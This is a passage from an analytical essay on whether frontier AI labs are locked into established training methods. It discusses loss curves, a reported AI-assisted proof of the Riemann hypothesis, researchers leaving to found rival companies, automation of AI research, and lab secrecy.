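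The years before the acceleration are better evidence of exploration. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved a great deal. He credits almost all of that progress to later stages of training and to reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

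The pattern also appears outside OpenAI. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose about half as fast as it did among the best open models generally, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. So a substantial share of progress seems to have come from outside pretraining, at least for open models.

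OpenAI developed reinforcement learning, the newer method, far enough to surpass what it could do with pretraining, then improved pretraining as well. A lab in a deep competency trap would have kept working on pretraining and put little effort into reinforcement learning. Rivals may have taken longer than OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. One question raised in the thread is whether the second jump came from the same method, adopted later.

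If Anthropic's jump came from a method whose value was already public, that method took about a year to have its full effect at another leading lab. Anthropic may have needed that long to practise it, as the competency trap would suggest, or may have had better uses for its staff and computing power in the meantime. The alternative explanation for the jump is that AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's research.

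How much exploration this amounts to depends on what counts as a different method. Reinforcement learning on reasoning was new compared with enlarging a chatbot, and its returns were uncertain, but it still starts from a pretrained model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the various methods in modern AI mostly harness what a model has learned by predicting a very large amount of data. By this description, labs have explored many ways to use a pretrained model but far fewer alternatives to it.

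Pachocki proposes that labs compare their models' losses and agree on limits that each lab would go past only once it could monitor its models well enough. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that such limits would lead labs to get more out of reinforcement learning or use the delay to find better ways to train. That might increase exploration, though not necessarily in a safe direction. A method that does not assign probabilities to text would have no comparable loss, so its developers would need another way to show how capable it was.

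### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further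 computer checks that confirmed it.

Labs developed the methods behind such models largely on problems with answers that a program could check, and mathematics benchmarks were among those they cited most often in their announcements. The proof is strong evidence against the reasonable worry that years of practice on contest problems would produce models that were good only at contest problems. Claude could not have memorized the answer to a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years.

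The proof is weaker evidence against a competency trap, because a trap depends on how the incumbent compares with an alternative. The incumbent has turned out to be very good at mathematics, but another method might have produced the same proof two years earlier or with a tenth of the computing power, and no one can tell from the proof alone. Still, it is now harder to argue that labs chose badly. In the earlier practice example, a challenger needed 33 trials to pass an incumbent that scored 80, and 47 to pass one that scored 90. Each major success by the incumbent similarly increases how much practice a real challenger needs to pass it.

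Mathematics also suits the incumbent training method unusually well. A computer can check a proof quickly, so a model can practise on as many problems as its developers can supply without anyone having to judge the results. Most of the problems that people think benchmarks neglect can't be checked this way. A proof in Lean is little evidence of whether the same training would teach a model to recognize that a user needs disagreement rather than praise, or whether an untried method would teach it better.

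### Researchers who leave to try other methods

Some researchers have left large labs to work on alternatives, with substantial funding. The amounts below come from founders' statements and press reports at the time.

| Founder | Former lab | New company | Approach | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | Safe Superintelligence | Mostly undisclosed | $3 billion by November 2025 |
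| Yann LeCun | Meta | AMI Labs | Predicting how a situation will develop, not the next word | $1.03 billion in March 2026 |
| David Silver | Google DeepMind | Ineffable Intelligence | Learning by trial and error without human data | $1.1 billion in April 2026 |
| Llion Jones | Google | Sakana AI | Several, including networks inspired by biology | $135 million in November 2025 |

Their reasons differ, and only some concern competition. When Sutskever and two co-founders announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, they said the company would be insulated from short-term commercial pressure. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever suggested that teams at AI companies choose reinforcement learning tasks with evaluations in mind, because they want good scores when a model is released. His account supports the claim that scores influence research, and he is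 an insider, but he also heads a rival company. He also said that AI was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research.

LeCun has argued for years that models trained to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence. Silver objects to relying on human data, an argument he and Richard Sutton set out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Jones, one of the inventors of the transformer (the network design behind nearly all large language models), told a conference in October 2025 that he was sick of transformers and that pressure to compete had narrowed research. Jerry Tworek, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, said when he left the company in January 2026 that he wanted to try kinds of research that were hard to do there.

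The large labs did explore new approaches. LeCun developed his approach while at Meta. The company trained its V-JEPA 2 model, released in June 2025, on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot data, the model could plan simple robot movements. Sutskever at OpenAI and Silver at Google DeepMind also spent years working on unproven ideas.

The early results are weak evidence of which methods are better. Safe Superintelligence had not released a model when Sutskever gave his interview, 17 months after its founding. In 2025, Sakana AI introduced the Continuous Thought Machine, a network that uses the timing of its neurons' activity. Its inventors said they wanted to share the idea, not to set new records. This is sensible for a new method that researchers have had little practice with, but it means the network's first scores are not evidence for or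 against a competency trap.

These companies are the best evidence that newcomers can move the industry forward by exploring new approaches, even if established labs are rigid and keep exploiting existing ones. Investors in these four cases evidently saw the chance of profit that Liebowitz and Margolis described.

There are two reasons for caution. The founders were already famous, and an unknown researcher with an equally good idea would have trouble raising a billion dollars. Although departures give the industry a new company, they may also make the old lab more uniform. If March's simulation applies here, a lab that loses its dissenters may lose its best source of new ideas.

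If a challenger eventually beat the incumbent, that would show that the large labs had missed something, but not necessarily that they should have seen it. If all four companies failed, that would be evidence against a competency trap only to the extent that their methods had been practiced about as much as the incumbent. The four companies have less money than the largest labs and had to start without those labs' accumulated data and software.

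### Whether automation makes challengers cheaper

AI now does part of the work of developing AI, which could change how much practice a new method can get. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

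Neither figure separates work on the incumbent from work on challengers. In principle, automation could help challengers more, since the shortage of skilled people affects them most. Suppose researchers' time and computing power each make up half the cost of a trial. If agents reduce the cost of researchers' time by 90%, a trial becomes 45% cheaper. The 33 trials that a challenger needed in the earlier example would then cost as much as about 18 did before.

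Computing power keeps the saving from being larger. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Ten times as much labour with the same computing power gives only about 3.5 times as much progress. So a challenger still has to compete with the incumbent for chips, and the incumbent's return on them is more certain.

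Small trials can be misleading. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes improvements that do little or even harm in small training runs but help a great deal in large ones. In its made-up example, a network design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the advantage grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase, it is about 1.4 at 10²¹ and 1.8 at 10²². A lab that adopted only methods with an advantage of at least 1.5 would reject this one after tests at 10²⁰ or 10²¹. It would have to test at 10²², 100 times the smallest size, to see the method's value, and agents that write code faster would not reduce the computation those tests require.

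OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of what people use agents for. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although its computing power had also grown. Agents wrote mostly research and infrastructure code, and their work on technical help and monitoring training runs increased notably. High-level planning made up a minimal share of their output. That share is a poor measure of influence, because a decision to cancel a project can be written in one sentence, while an experiment takes thousands of lines of code. But OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities.

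OpenAI describes much of AI research as working new improvements into one of its core models. Agents that speed up this work will mainly help methods that fit those models. Like people, agents may also be better at using established methods because most of the code and papers they learned from cover those methods. Nobody has published a comparison of how well agents work on familiar and unfamiliar methods, though it would be fairly easy to make.

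In August 2026, OpenAI imposed extra security on its Astra models, and the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59.2% in the following week. Allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, so researchers evidently had other uses for the chips. The episode shows that a lab can redirect its resources quickly, but it doesn't show exploration, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the researchers tried unfamiliar methods or ran their usual ones on different models.

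Faster research won't necessarily make switching more worthwhile. In the practice example, a lab that switched to the better method didn't recover its losses until trial 97, which takes about two years at four trials a month and one year at eight. But if rivals are also replacing methods twice as fast, the lab has only half as long to benefit from the switch, and it is no better off. Automation makes switching more worthwhile when trials become cheaper or quicker relative to how quickly methods go out of date.

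The incumbent could also run out of improvements sooner. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that faster research uses up the easy gains faster, so each new one takes more work. That should eventually make challengers more attractive, but the evidence so far suggests that the incumbent hasn't reached that point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

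METR's figure is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively credited about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, while Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after allowing for growth in computing power. Automation has probably sped up the incumbent more than its challengers so far, because labs have used most of it on the incumbent. It has also reduced the resources needed to try challengers, but a lab has to decide to use what it saves on them.

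### What labs leave out

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees, which is far more access than outsiders usually get. But Anthropic redacted from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

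A lab can announce a successful method once it has a product to sell, but a list of failed methods would save rivals the work of trying them. Competitive labs therefore have the most reason to hide the alternatives they tested briefly and dropped, which are the most useful evidence about competency traps.

Labs also have reasons for what they publish. Pachocki and Kaplan both released their loss curves as part of a proposal for pacing AI development, and rapid progress makes that proposal more urgent. Neither company chose its figures to show how widely it explores. That motive doesn't make the figures wrong, and Pachocki acknowledges that publishing them helps competitors see where OpenAI stands.

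OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update has the opposite problem. A public failure forced the company to explain itself, so its staff wrote the account already knowing which warning had mattered. There was also no comparison group of users for whom OpenAI had followed its testers' advice, and one company's experience can't show how often labs across the industry favor metrics over sound judgment.

Anthropic's plan to place evaluators from several outside organizations inside the company could provide better records. Besides checking safety practices, the evaluators could record each decision to drop a method when managers make it, including the method's scores, how much practice the lab had with it, and the reasons for stopping. Managers could then not revise their reasons after learning how the method had done elsewhere, and the evaluators could compare decisions across labs without publishing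 the methods.
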